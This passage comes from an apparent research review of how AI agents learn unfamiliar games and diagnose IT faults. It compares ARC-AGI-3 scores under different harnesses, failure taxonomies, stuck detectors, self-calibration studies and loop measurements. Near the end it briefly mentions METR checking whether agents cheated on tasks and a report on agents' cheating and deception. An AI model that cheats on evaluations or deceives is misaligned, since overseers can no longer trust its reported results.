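OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning from turn to turn, and instead of deleting old messages, it summarised the history when it grew too long, which it calls compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level with the official harness.

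OpenAI was assessing its own model and had a commercial interest in a higher score. It also reports one result for both settings together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The comparison is still a good one because the model and the games stayed the same.

With both settings on, Sol still scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester. OpenAI does not analyse the games that went badly, so the remaining gap could come from wrong theories or from correct theories that took too many actions to find.

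The result also doesn't show that the harness caused the failures in ARC Prize's May analysis, since nobody reran those games with the reasoning kept. The harness may explain GPT-5.5's failures better than Opus 4.7's. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes the unresolved question of whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

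*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) provides stronger evidence that GPT-5.5 could learn these games. In the paper's harness, the model writes its theory of the game as a Python program, checks it against everything that has happened so far, simplifies it, and uses it to plan before acting. With this harness, GPT-5.5 completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%. Its official score of 0.43% comes from harder games, but their difficulty can hardly explain the whole difference.

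### What counts as a fair harness

ARC Prize had kept its harness simple because it wants to measure how well a model deals with something new, and a harness can contain the designer's knowledge of the games. To demonstrate this, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

A high score with a specialised harness may be a poor guide to how the same model would do on the next unfamiliar problem. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games and then tested the harnesses on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, tr87, but stayed at 0% on another game, bp35.

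OpenAI's two settings are different because neither was made for these games. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted this distinction in his reply, The Decoder reports. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them. He admitted this could make comparisons between companies less equal, but thought it acceptable as long as the settings and cost were clearly reported.

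ARC Prize now allows for two sets of official results. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context features that a model's developer designed for it, including retained reasoning and compaction. The difference was large for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. These are the scores on the semi-private games from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, at each setting for how much the model reasons:

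| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Most people quote the best results, 62.7% and 99.9%. The 99.9% result cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The top row suggests that retained reasoning is not the whole explanation. With reasoning set to none, the model should have little or no private thinking to keep, yet the Adapter still raised its score by more than 60 points, so compaction or something else in the Adapter must have helped. In the Standard column, Astra unexpectedly did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model that can't think privately thinks in its reply, which the Standard harness keeps. ARC Prize did not test this explanation.

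The two harnesses test different things. ARC Prize argues that a generally intelligent system should be able to decide for itself what to write down, and the Standard harness tests that. OpenAI argues that a test should resemble the way people use the model. The Adapter is probably the fairer test of whether an agent can learn from its mistakes during a run, because the human testers had no notes but could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

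The scores can mislead if the harness isn't named. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" the benchmark with 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports then compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness.

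### How much of the rise comes from the model?

A model's effect is easiest to see when the harness stays the same. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Opus 5 scored 30.16% with the official harness. Less than eight weeks earlier, Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5%. Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had finished before.

Custom harnesses provide further comparisons. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes one called NOOA, in which agents build a model of the game and store what they learn in a memory system. The authors ran it with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The table puts these results beside the ones above, with each row changing either the harness or the model:

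| What changed | Games | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness: Sol, from official to retained reasoning and compaction | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Harness: Sol, from official to NOOA | Public | 13.3% | 85.1% |
| Harness: Astra, from Standard to Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Model: GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, both writing Python models of the game | Public | 41.3% | 58.1% |
| Model: GPT-5.5 to Sol, both in NOOA | Public | 50.2% | 85.1% |
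| Model: Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, official harness | Semi-private | 1.5% | 30.2% |
| Model: Sol to Astra, official harness | Semi-private | 7.8% | 62.7% |

The model and the harness both matter a great deal, and the effect of each depends on the other. Going from Sol in the official harness to Astra in the Adapter raises the score by about 92 points. If we change the model first, it accounts for 55 of these points and the harness for 37. Changing the harness first would probably give a different split, but we can't calculate it because no official Adapter score for Sol is available. OpenAI's two settings added only 25 points to Sol's score on the easier public games, so Astra seems to have made better use of similar help.

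A strong enough harness can hide the difference between models altogether. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score for Opus 5 on the public games. The company is promoting its own software, but its method is informative. The software starts a new agent each time it needs more moves, so the agent has no long conversation to remember. The agent can search a complete log of the game, and it can write and run programs. This suggests that a model doesn't need its old private reasoning if it has another reliable way to recover what happened.

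Memory and tools don't guarantee success, however. In May, an entry by ARC Prize itself on the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* used a harness called OpenClaw to give agents both, and scored 5.2% on the public games.

Newer models' gains may reflect better learning or just better preparation. ARC Prize credits Opus 5's result to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public, so it could have trained Opus 5 on similar puzzles. There is no direct evidence that it did.

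Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games that Ning runs. In one game with familiar mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated case, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later said that Opus 5 had improved across Witness more broadly, but by far less than on ARC-AGI-3. The model probably got better at working out unfamiliar games, but the jump from 1.5% to 30.2% may overstate the improvement.

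### Do newer agents revise their theories?

A high score could mean that an agent forms fewer wrong theories or that it drops them sooner. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence by comparing 250 runs by language models on the public games with 144 games completed by people who thought aloud as they played. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling, and the researchers checked samples of its work.

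In 119 successful runs, models in three custom harnesses accepted a false rule about the game 593 times, or about five times per run. They later corrected 451 of these errors (76%). This count covers only successful runs, whereas the household cases of belief inertia were all failures.

The count includes only games that agents won, so it leaves out any agent that lost because it never gave up a crucial mistake. The rate of correction across all runs is therefore probably lower. Agents won without correcting the other 142 false rules, much as Opus 4.7 got through the first level of ka59.

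Comparisons with old games were also less of a problem than ARC Prize's examples suggest. An analogy can be a good first guess if the player gives it up when it fails. Models used an analogy from outside the game in 22% of their successful runs, and people did so in 26% of theirs. One model saw that a game resembled peg solitaire. A person playing bp35 thought an object was a teleporting pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea when it did not work.

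A newer Claude model, running in a harness called Schema, also handled ar25 more carefully than Opus 4.7, which had lost the right theory in that game. The newer model wrote that the goal was still unknown, considered several possibilities, such as lining a shape up with a target or fitting it into a template, and used the results of its actions to find the right one.

Schema has the model write its theory as a program, as GPT-5.5 did when it completed 15 games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains why this could help an agent revise its beliefs. A program makes a definite prediction about the next grid. If the prediction fails, the agent has concrete evidence that something needs to change, though a correct prediction doesn't show that the whole theory is right. The harness makes up for weak self-monitoring because the agent no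 longer has to notice a failed prediction unaided. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote its own program to compare its predictions with what it observed in the maze game tu93.

The checks may not fully explain the system's success, because the researchers who had GPT-5.5 write Python models of the games had not yet tested the system with individual parts removed. They report that its results varied from run to run and still depended heavily on how the agent explored and formed its hypotheses.

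Astra's results are the clearest sign that the harness affects what an agent continues to believe. Liu and colleagues counted how often a model worked out a rule correctly and later abandoned it, as Opus 4.7 had in ar25. Astra did this with 55 of 221 rules (25%) under the Standard harness and 4 of 132 (3%) under the Provider Adapter. It played the same 25 games under both, completing 12 with the Standard harness and all 25 with the Adapter.

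Astra took careful notes in the Standard harness. It invented a compact notation for object positions, rules and unfinished plans. One note read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". A note like this preserves the next moves, but not necessarily the evidence behind them. That may be one reason the model later gave up rules it had worked out correctly.

However, the gap between 25% and 3% probably overstates the real difference. The Adapter hides Astra's reasoning, and Liu and colleagues found evidence in only 41% of cases that it had understood a rule, compared with 78% for the Standard harness. Astra may have revised its theories without leaving a visible trace. Runs that go badly can also last longer, which gives the agent more time to lose a correct idea. Liu and colleagues warn against comparing these rates too closely.

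Astra's moves offer some evidence that doesn't depend on reading its thoughts. With the Adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it can't have spent long acting on wrong theories. But private thinking doesn't count as an action, so Astra could have considered and rejected many wrong theories before making a move. Liu and colleagues did not study GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, so their data can't show whether newer models form fewer wrong theories than those two did.

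## IT incident agents: can an agent tell that it is stuck?

An agent looking for the cause of a computer fault has to judge for itself whether its diagnosis is right and when to stop. It gets no signal like the one in an ARC-AGI-3 game, where the next level appears once the agent has solved the current one. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, examined 310 runs of this kind to find which failures separate unsuccessful runs from successful ones.

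The tasks come from ITBench, an open-source benchmark in which the agent plays a site reliability engineer, someone who keeps an online service running. The agent receives alerts, searches logs, performance measurements and records of recent changes, and then names the component that caused the fault. In one scenario, a changed setting makes a program send far more requests than usual, which overloads the part of the service that receives them. The errors appear in the overloaded part, but the correct answer includes the setting. The score is recall, the share of the true causes that the agent names.

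### Labelling a failed run

The researchers described the failures with MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. It has 14 failure modes, and five of them bear on whether an agent can tell how its work is going:

- Step repetition: needlessly redoing a completed step.
- Unaware of termination conditions: not recognising what should end the work, and so continuing for too long.
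- Premature termination: stopping before reaching the goal.
- No or incomplete verification: leaving out some or all of the checks on the result.
- Incorrect verification: checking, but failing to validate something crucial.

MAST files the first two under "system design issues". That is a decision about categories, not evidence that the harness caused any particular repeat.

To develop the taxonomy, six experts read 150 runs. Three annotators then labelled small batches independently and revised the definitions until they agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. This statistic corrects for agreement by luck:

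κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 to label the larger collection of runs in their paper, giving it the definitions and some labelled examples. Its kappa with the human experts was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported matched theirs.

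Sebin and colleagues do not say whether a model or a person labelled the ITBench runs, or how accurate the labels were. The earlier checks used conversations between several agents, whereas an ITBench agent mostly exchanges messages with its tools. These are the overall results:

| Model | Runs | Mean recall | Different failure modes per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
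| Kimi K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash tended to fail in one identifiable way, usually by accepting a diagnosis without proper proof. In 92% of its failed runs, Kimi K2 worked out the right next step but then ran a redundant or irrelevant command. In about a quarter of them, it also abandoned the incident to debug its own scripts after a tool returned a minor error. GPT-OSS-120B lost track of earlier parts of the conversation in 24% of its runs, compared with 7% for Kimi K2 and none for Gemini.

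Sebin and colleagues describe GPT-OSS-120B's failures as a cascade that starts with one small mismatch. They may be right, but counting failure modes doesn't show which failure came first or whether one caused another.

Other models have since overtaken all three. On a newer version of the benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol leads on one accuracy measure with 56.2%, and GPT-6 Astra takes the fewest turns, at 12.9 per task. Astra could be finishing sooner because it diagnoses problems quickly or because it gives up early, so the turn count alone doesn't show that it monitors itself better.

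### Which failures were fatal

Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, report on what appears to be the same agent and give separate rates for successful and failed runs:

| Failure mode | Model | In successful runs | In failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect verification | Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 66% |
| Incorrect verification | Kimi K2 | 43% | 83% |
| Incorrect verification | GPT-OSS-120B | 50% | 94% |
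| Step repetition | Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 59% |

Repetition was not a reliable sign of failure. Gemini repeated steps somewhat more often in its successful runs, although it failed so rarely that the difference could be chance. Kimi K2 repeated steps in over 90% of its successful runs.

The two publications share authors but explain the repeats differently. Sebin and colleagues consider them mostly harmless, because an engineer may query the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. Jha and colleagues looked for repeats that served a purpose and found no evidence of any. The vast majority were failed commands that the agent ran again without correcting them. Jha and colleagues' account is more convincing, because their agents only diagnosed faults and made no repairs whose effects they could monitor. The repeats were probably wasteful, but the agents usually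 moved on from them.

Incorrect verification was a much better sign of failure. Kimi K2's failed runs also had more premature stopping and more failure to recognise when to stop than its successful ones, by what appear to be 46 and 43 percentage points. Sebin and colleagues list incorrect verification as fatal in one place and recoverable in another. Both labels have some basis, because it is far more common in failed runs but also occurred in half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs, although there were only about a dozen of those.

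The link between incorrect verification and failure also comes partly from how annotators label the checks. When an agent confirms a wrong diagnosis, an annotator who knows the answer can label the confirmation an incorrect verification only because the diagnosis was wrong. To find out whether bad checking causes failure, annotators would have to judge the checks without knowing how the run ended.

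### Three parts of self-monitoring

The ITBench results show that self-monitoring is more than one ability. An agent may need to notice that it is repeating itself, judge that its approach is failing, and find an alternative. In the date-parser example, this means seeing that step 3 is the same as step 2, concluding that edits to `src/dates.py` have no effect on the test, and thinking to check which file the test imports.

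An agent can do one of these without the others. Kimi K2 repeated earlier steps in nearly all its successful runs, so it can't have needed perfect awareness of repetition to succeed. An agent can also replace one bad approach with another. *TRACE*, an analysis of around 10,000 runs by seven models, makes a similar distinction between failures of planning and action, failures of monitoring, and failures to evaluate the outcome.

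This splits the self-monitoring explanation into claims that researchers can test separately. If an agent lacks only the first ability, a program that counts repeats should be enough to get it unstuck.

### What a stuck detector can see

Some harnesses already include such a program. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, has a stuck detector that is on by default and can halt a run. It looks for five patterns:

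- the same action and the same observation, four or more times
- the same action leading to an error, three or more times
- three or more messages in a row from the agent without user input or real progress
- two action-observation pairs that alternate for six or more cycles
- repeated errors because the context is full

A rule like this needs no judgement from the model and takes almost no compute. It would have caught an agent that kept sending the same broken command. It might also have stopped o3-mini's long run of near-identical messages in Vending-Bench, unless it counted the harness's automatic reminders as user input.

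Like other rules that count consecutive repeats, it would miss the date-parser run. It would also miss Claude Opus 4.5 circling the Pokémon gym for four days, because the position and the attempted move kept changing. A simple text comparison can miss even an exact repeat if the output includes the current time, and comparing text can't show that an agent holds a false belief.

The detector can also raise false alarms. An agent that checks a slow build four times and reads "still running" each time matches the first pattern exactly. Raising the threshold would prevent some of these alarms but let real loops run longer.

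OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, lets them adjust its detector for this reason. By default, two calls count as the same only if all their inputs match. Developers can change that definition, which could catch some varied retries. They can also exempt tools that are harmless to call repeatedly. The detector can hand the next turn to a stronger model and then switch back. This is more useful than halting because the stronger model can help find an alternative. In CodeGym, the duplicate blocker stopped repeated calls from running but did not change the success rate.

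### The dispute over self-correction

It is harder to write a simple rule for judging when an approach is failing, and researchers have argued since 2023 about whether language models can judge this themselves. That year, Shinn, Cassano and colleagues introduced Reflexion, the method of written self-critique that Chen and colleagues later tried in CodeGym. Agents with these critiques in context on their next attempt solved many more ALFWorld tasks than agents without them.

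But in ALFWorld, a hand-written rule detected that the agent was stuck, and the model then explained the failure. The rule triggered this reflection when the agent had repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions.

Huang, Chen and colleagues challenged the wider claim later in 2023, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They pointed out that some reported gains, including some of Reflexion's, came from experiments that used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When they asked models to review their own answers to reasoning questions without this help, accuracy generally fell, because the models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they fixed wrong ones.

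These findings are compatible because a model may make good use of a signal that it has failed and still be unable to produce that signal alone. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind later reported, in 2024, that reinforcement learning could teach a model to improve its answers without outside feedback, so Huang's result is not a permanent limit. Even a clear signal is not always enough. Reflexion barely changed Qwen3-8B's behaviour in CodeGym, and in the running-sum experiment a prompt to check earlier totals sometimes introduced new mistakes.

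Software agents usually get an outside signal because a test passes or fails. ITBench agents are closer to the situation Huang and colleagues studied. Jha and colleagues explain that an agent verifies a diagnosis by acting on it, and that changing a live system based on a wrong diagnosis is risky.

Sebin and colleagues recommend that the harness require hard evidence, such as a cleared alert, before an agent may finish. This makes sense for an agent that carries out repairs, though even a cleared alert can mislead. In an example from Jha and colleagues, a flash sale sends so much traffic through a service that its database runs out of memory. Restarting the database helps only until the memory fills up again, so for a while a cleared alert would seem to confirm the wrong diagnosis.

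The case for this remedy also rests on results from other systems. Sebin and colleagues say that prompt changes improve results by at most about 15.6%, while structural changes have improved them by up to 53%. But Cemri and colleagues credit their 15.6% gain to adding a verification step to ChatDev, a group of agents that write software together. Sebin and colleagues report no test of their recommendations on ITBench.

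### Can an agent predict its own failure?

A direct way to test an agent's judgement is to ask it during the run how likely it is to succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) did this with ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 software-repair tasks. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task, and after every call it had to estimate how likely it was to eventually succeed.

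The researchers looked at two properties of these estimates. Overconfidence is the average estimate minus the true success rate. Discrimination is whether the estimates are higher for the tasks that the model goes on to solve, which they measured with a statistic called AUROC:

AUROC = P(p̂ₛ > p̂_f) + ½ P(p̂ₛ = p̂_f)

Here p̂ₛ is the estimate for a randomly chosen success and p̂_f is the estimate for a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

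All ten models were overconfident. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked, although the researchers had expected the models' estimates to improve as they learned more about each task. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. At first they got better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, because their confidence rose quickly on the ones they would solve. Their confidence then crept up on the tasks they would fail, and they ended up worse at telling the two apart than when they started. Only four of the ten models could separate successes from failures significantly better after submitting an answer than after the first step. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

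This is good evidence that these agents did not reliably detect when a run was going badly. It doesn't show what an agent would have done with a better estimate, and the models all date from 2025 or earlier.

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether models learn from being told they failed. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the context. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average.

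By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. The models that improved did so mainly by taking fewer contracts, and got little better at telling which ones they could complete. They did learn from failure within the task, but what they learned was mostly general caution.

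Training can improve an agent's estimates of whether it will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an ALFWorld agent with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its stated confidence at each step matched the final outcome. The expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. An agent that always claimed a 90% chance of success but succeeded 48% of the time would have an error of 0.42. The training did not reduce the agent's success rate.

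But the trained agent mostly learned which tasks were too hard for it, and it could recognise these from the first step. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An agent would need this second skill to recognise that it is stuck and that another approach might work.

Predictors outside the model have the same problem. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites one that uses only fixed properties of a software-repair task, before the agent has started. It reaches an AUROC of 0.841, within the range of systems that monitor the agent as it works. A predictor can therefore score well by identifying hard tasks, which helps in choosing a model for the job but not in deciding when to interrupt a run.

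Some runs may also give little sign midway of whether they will fail. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that, in long information searches, measures of uncertainty clearly separated successes from failures only near the end. Agents often dropped one line of search and started another, so an agent that seemed lost halfway through could still recover. Retrying after a run ended with low confidence worked better than intervening during the run.

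### Finding somewhere else to look

An agent that knows its theory is wrong still needs another one to examine. Finding one seems to have been a large part of the difficulty in ITBench. Jha and colleagues found that agents seldom ignored evidence in their context. More often, the evidence never entered their context because they had not followed the connections from the failing component to the real cause. When the researchers reordered the investigation to follow those connections, without adding any information, the rate of consistent success rose by between 14% and 70%, depending on the model.

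Their remedy, EoG, uses a fixed program instead of the model to choose which component to examine, based on a map of the system. The model receives the data for that component and labels it as healthy, a symptom, the origin of the fault, or undecided. If the label changes, the program notifies the neighbouring components and puts them back in the queue. In the flash-sale example, the model first labels the database as the origin. Traffic figures then show that it was overloaded from outside, so the model changes the label to "symptom", and the notifications lead back to the sale. If a label keeps flipping, the program sets it to "undecided" so that the process can end.

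Jha and colleagues ran 35 scenarios three times each. These are the recall scores when a diagnosis had to be right in at least two of the three runs:

| Model | Ordinary agent | Agent told to follow the EoG procedure | EoG without messages between components | Full EoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.4% | 2.9% | 82.9% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3% | 0.0% | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 0.0% | 77.1% | 88.6% |

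Most of the gain came from the systematic search, and a smaller part came from the messages that prompt the model to revise a label. The same models could evidently recognise a cause when a program directed them to it. EoG also filters the data and gives the model expert advice on telling causes from symptoms, so the gain can't all be attributed to the program's bookkeeping.

The figures in the second column are odd, so they don't prove that a model can't monitor its own search even when it knows the procedure. With those instructions, Gemini 3 Flash found the cause in at least one of three runs in 71.4% of scenarios, but never in more than one. If every run had the same independent chance of success, it should have found the cause at least twice in about 27% of scenarios. A fault in the test may partly explain why it never did.

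*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that adding scaffolding, the software around a model, did not consistently improve reliability. EoG's scaffolding helped, but it had a map of how the parts of the system depend on one another, which many tasks lack. Whenever the model's first idea was wrong, the program could use the map to find a sensible next place to look.

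## Do newer models repeat mistakes less often?

A small study by METR suggests that they do, although it compares two models that are now several generations old. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, took 31 failed runs by an agent using a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by an agent using o1. They gave each run a single label for why it had failed:

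| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The first label covers runs in which the agent kept doing something that made no progress, such as rerunning a command that produced the same error each time. It accounted for 39% of GPT-4's failures and 6% of o1's. The samples are small, but chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

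The rise in early abandonment is weaker evidence. Each run has only one label, so when repetition falls, the other labels' shares must rise. Excluding repetition failures, agents abandoned the task in 8 of the 19 remaining cases with GPT-4 (42%) and 16 of 30 with o1 (53%). That difference could easily be due to chance.

The two agents also failed on different tasks. o1 solved more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones, where an agent may go wrong in other ways. METR also gave o1 a modified harness because it seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback in the ordinary one. Some of the fall in repetition may be due to that change. Even with the same harness, the comparison couldn't identify the cause, because the models differ in both release date and training for reasoning.

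METR does not appear to have repeated this count for later models. When METR measures a new model's time horizon, its staff check whether the agent cheated and whether it had enough tokens, but they don't publish a breakdown of other failures. Its 2026 work on transcripts has had different aims. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) links to an analysis of how much time coding agents save, and its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) covers incidents of cheating and deception.

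### Measuring loops with TIDE

*TIDE* (February 2026) is a broader comparison of 17 models on three puzzles and two simulations (household tasks in ALFWorld and online shopping in WebShop). It measures looping with the Loop Ratio, which a program can calculate from any record of states and actions.

The calculation starts by finding cycles. A cycle is a series of actions that brings the environment back to an earlier state without passing through any other state twice. An action that changes nothing is a cycle of length one. A cycle counts as a loop only if it exactly repeats the cycle immediately before it. The Loop Ratio is then

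LR = Σ (j − i) / N

where each loop begins at step i and ends at step j, and N is the total number of actions in all the model's runs. The first cycle is free because an agent may have a good reason to return to an earlier state, such as trying a different route from there.

FrozenLake, one of the puzzles, asks the agent to cross a grid to a target without falling into a hole. Suppose that an agent starts in the top-left corner of a grid four squares wide, with the target at the right-hand end of the second row. If moves always work unless a wall is in the way, an invented run of ten moves could go like this:

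| Move | Action | Result | Counts as a loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up | Hits the wall | No, first cycle |
| 2 | Up | Hits the wall | Yes |
| 3 | Up | Hits the wall | Yes |
| 4 | Right | Moves to the second column | No |
| 5 | Up | Hits the wall | No, new square |
| 6 | Up | Hits the wall | Yes |
| 7 | Right | Moves to the third column | No |
| 8 | Right | Moves to the fourth column | No |
| 9 | Right | Hits the wall | No, new cycle |
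| 10 | Down | Reaches the target | No |

Three of the ten moves are loops, so the Loop Ratio is 30%, although the agent wasted six moves on walls. Move 5 is much the same mistake as the first three, but it doesn't count because the agent made it on a different square.

The paper's published ratios may leave out loops of more than one action. An agent that keeps stepping right and then left should count as looping under the paper's definition. But the paper's pseudocode updates its record of the latest cycle at every step of such a pattern, so it never finds two matching cycles in a row. If the actual program works the same way, the ratios would miss an agent like the one in ALFWorld that kept swapping two bars of soap.

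### Size, release date and thinking

These are the Loop Ratios for 11 of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Sudoku | FrozenLake | BlocksWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.5 | 32.0 | 15.8 | 0.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 34.3 | 9.8 | 28.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 4.2 | 37.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 2.2 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.7 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
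| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Phi-4 | 21.0 | 24.3 | 12.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 35.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, thinking | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never looped. DeepSeek-V3.2 ran with thinking turned off, so a model doesn't need to reason at length before each action to avoid this kind of repetition. DeepSeek-V3.2 still failed 59% of the WebShop tasks, mostly for reasons other than looping.

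The researchers conclude that larger models in the same family consistently loop less. That holds in most cases, including all five environments for GLM-4, which was tested at 9 and 32 billion parameters. In FrozenLake, however, the larger model looped more in two families. The Loop Ratio rose from 32.0% to 37.7% between the ordinary versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B, and from 5.4% to 9.5% between the two Llama models. The Llama models also belong to different releases, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

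Newer models do not always loop less than older ones. Qwen3-4B came out after Llama-3.1-8B but looped far more in FrozenLake and WebShop, though it is also half the size. gpt-oss-120b is newer and larger than Llama-3.1-8B and was trained to reason. In ALFWorld, 9.5% of its actions were in loops, compared with 0.9% of Llama's, even though it solved three times as many tasks.

The effect of thinking depends on the environment. With thinking, all three pairs in the table looped less in FrozenLake and more in ALFWorld, though the ALFWorld rates stayed below 5%. Qwen3-4B also looped more with thinking in Sudoku and in BlocksWorld, where the agent rearranges stacks of blocks. In WebShop, Phi-4 had a Loop Ratio of 2.6%, compared with 35.7% for its reasoning version. These pairs are the study's closest test of thinking alone, but the models also had different training, which could also have affected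 the results.

Some models looped more but also solved more tasks. With thinking, Qwen3-4B solved 77% of the BlocksWorld tasks, up from 40%, while its Loop Ratio nearly doubled. Phi-4-reasoning also solved slightly more WebShop tasks than Phi-4. One possible reason is that the ratio pools the actions from all runs, and unsuccessful runs usually last longer than successful ones. Suppose that eight out of ten runs succeed in five actions each, while the other two each take 20 actions, 15 of them in loops. The Loop Ratio is then 30 out of 80 actions, or 37.5%, even though most of the runs contain no loops.

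The study found a clear gap between its strongest models and many of the small ones, but the cause is unclear because the large commercial and open models differ from the small ones in size, training data, developer and often age. To test whether release date matters, researchers would have to run successive models of similar size from one developer, with the same harness and amount of thinking.

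### Are looping models overconfident?

In an appendix, the researchers ask why models loop. They compare how concentrated a model's choices are during loops and at other times, using entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each option. Entropy is low when the model strongly favours one option. An even choice between two options has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while a 99% preference for one of them has 0.06. The models' actions had much lower entropy inside loops than outside them, and the researchers attribute most loops to overconfidence.

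The measurements show that the repeated actions were predictable, but not that the model rated them likely to work. The copying that Gumaan measured could also lower the entropy once an action appears several times in the context, which would make the low entropy a result of the loop instead of its cause. Measuring entropy just before the first repeat would help show whether it was already low when the loop began.

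### Loops on a screen

The near-zero results come from environments that describe everything in text. Measured by the same Loop Ratio, large models still looped in existing records of agents that operate phones and computers through screenshots. Qwen3-VL-235B spent 32.6% of its actions in loops in AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent 1.4% in OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, but 21.6% in a similar test on Windows.

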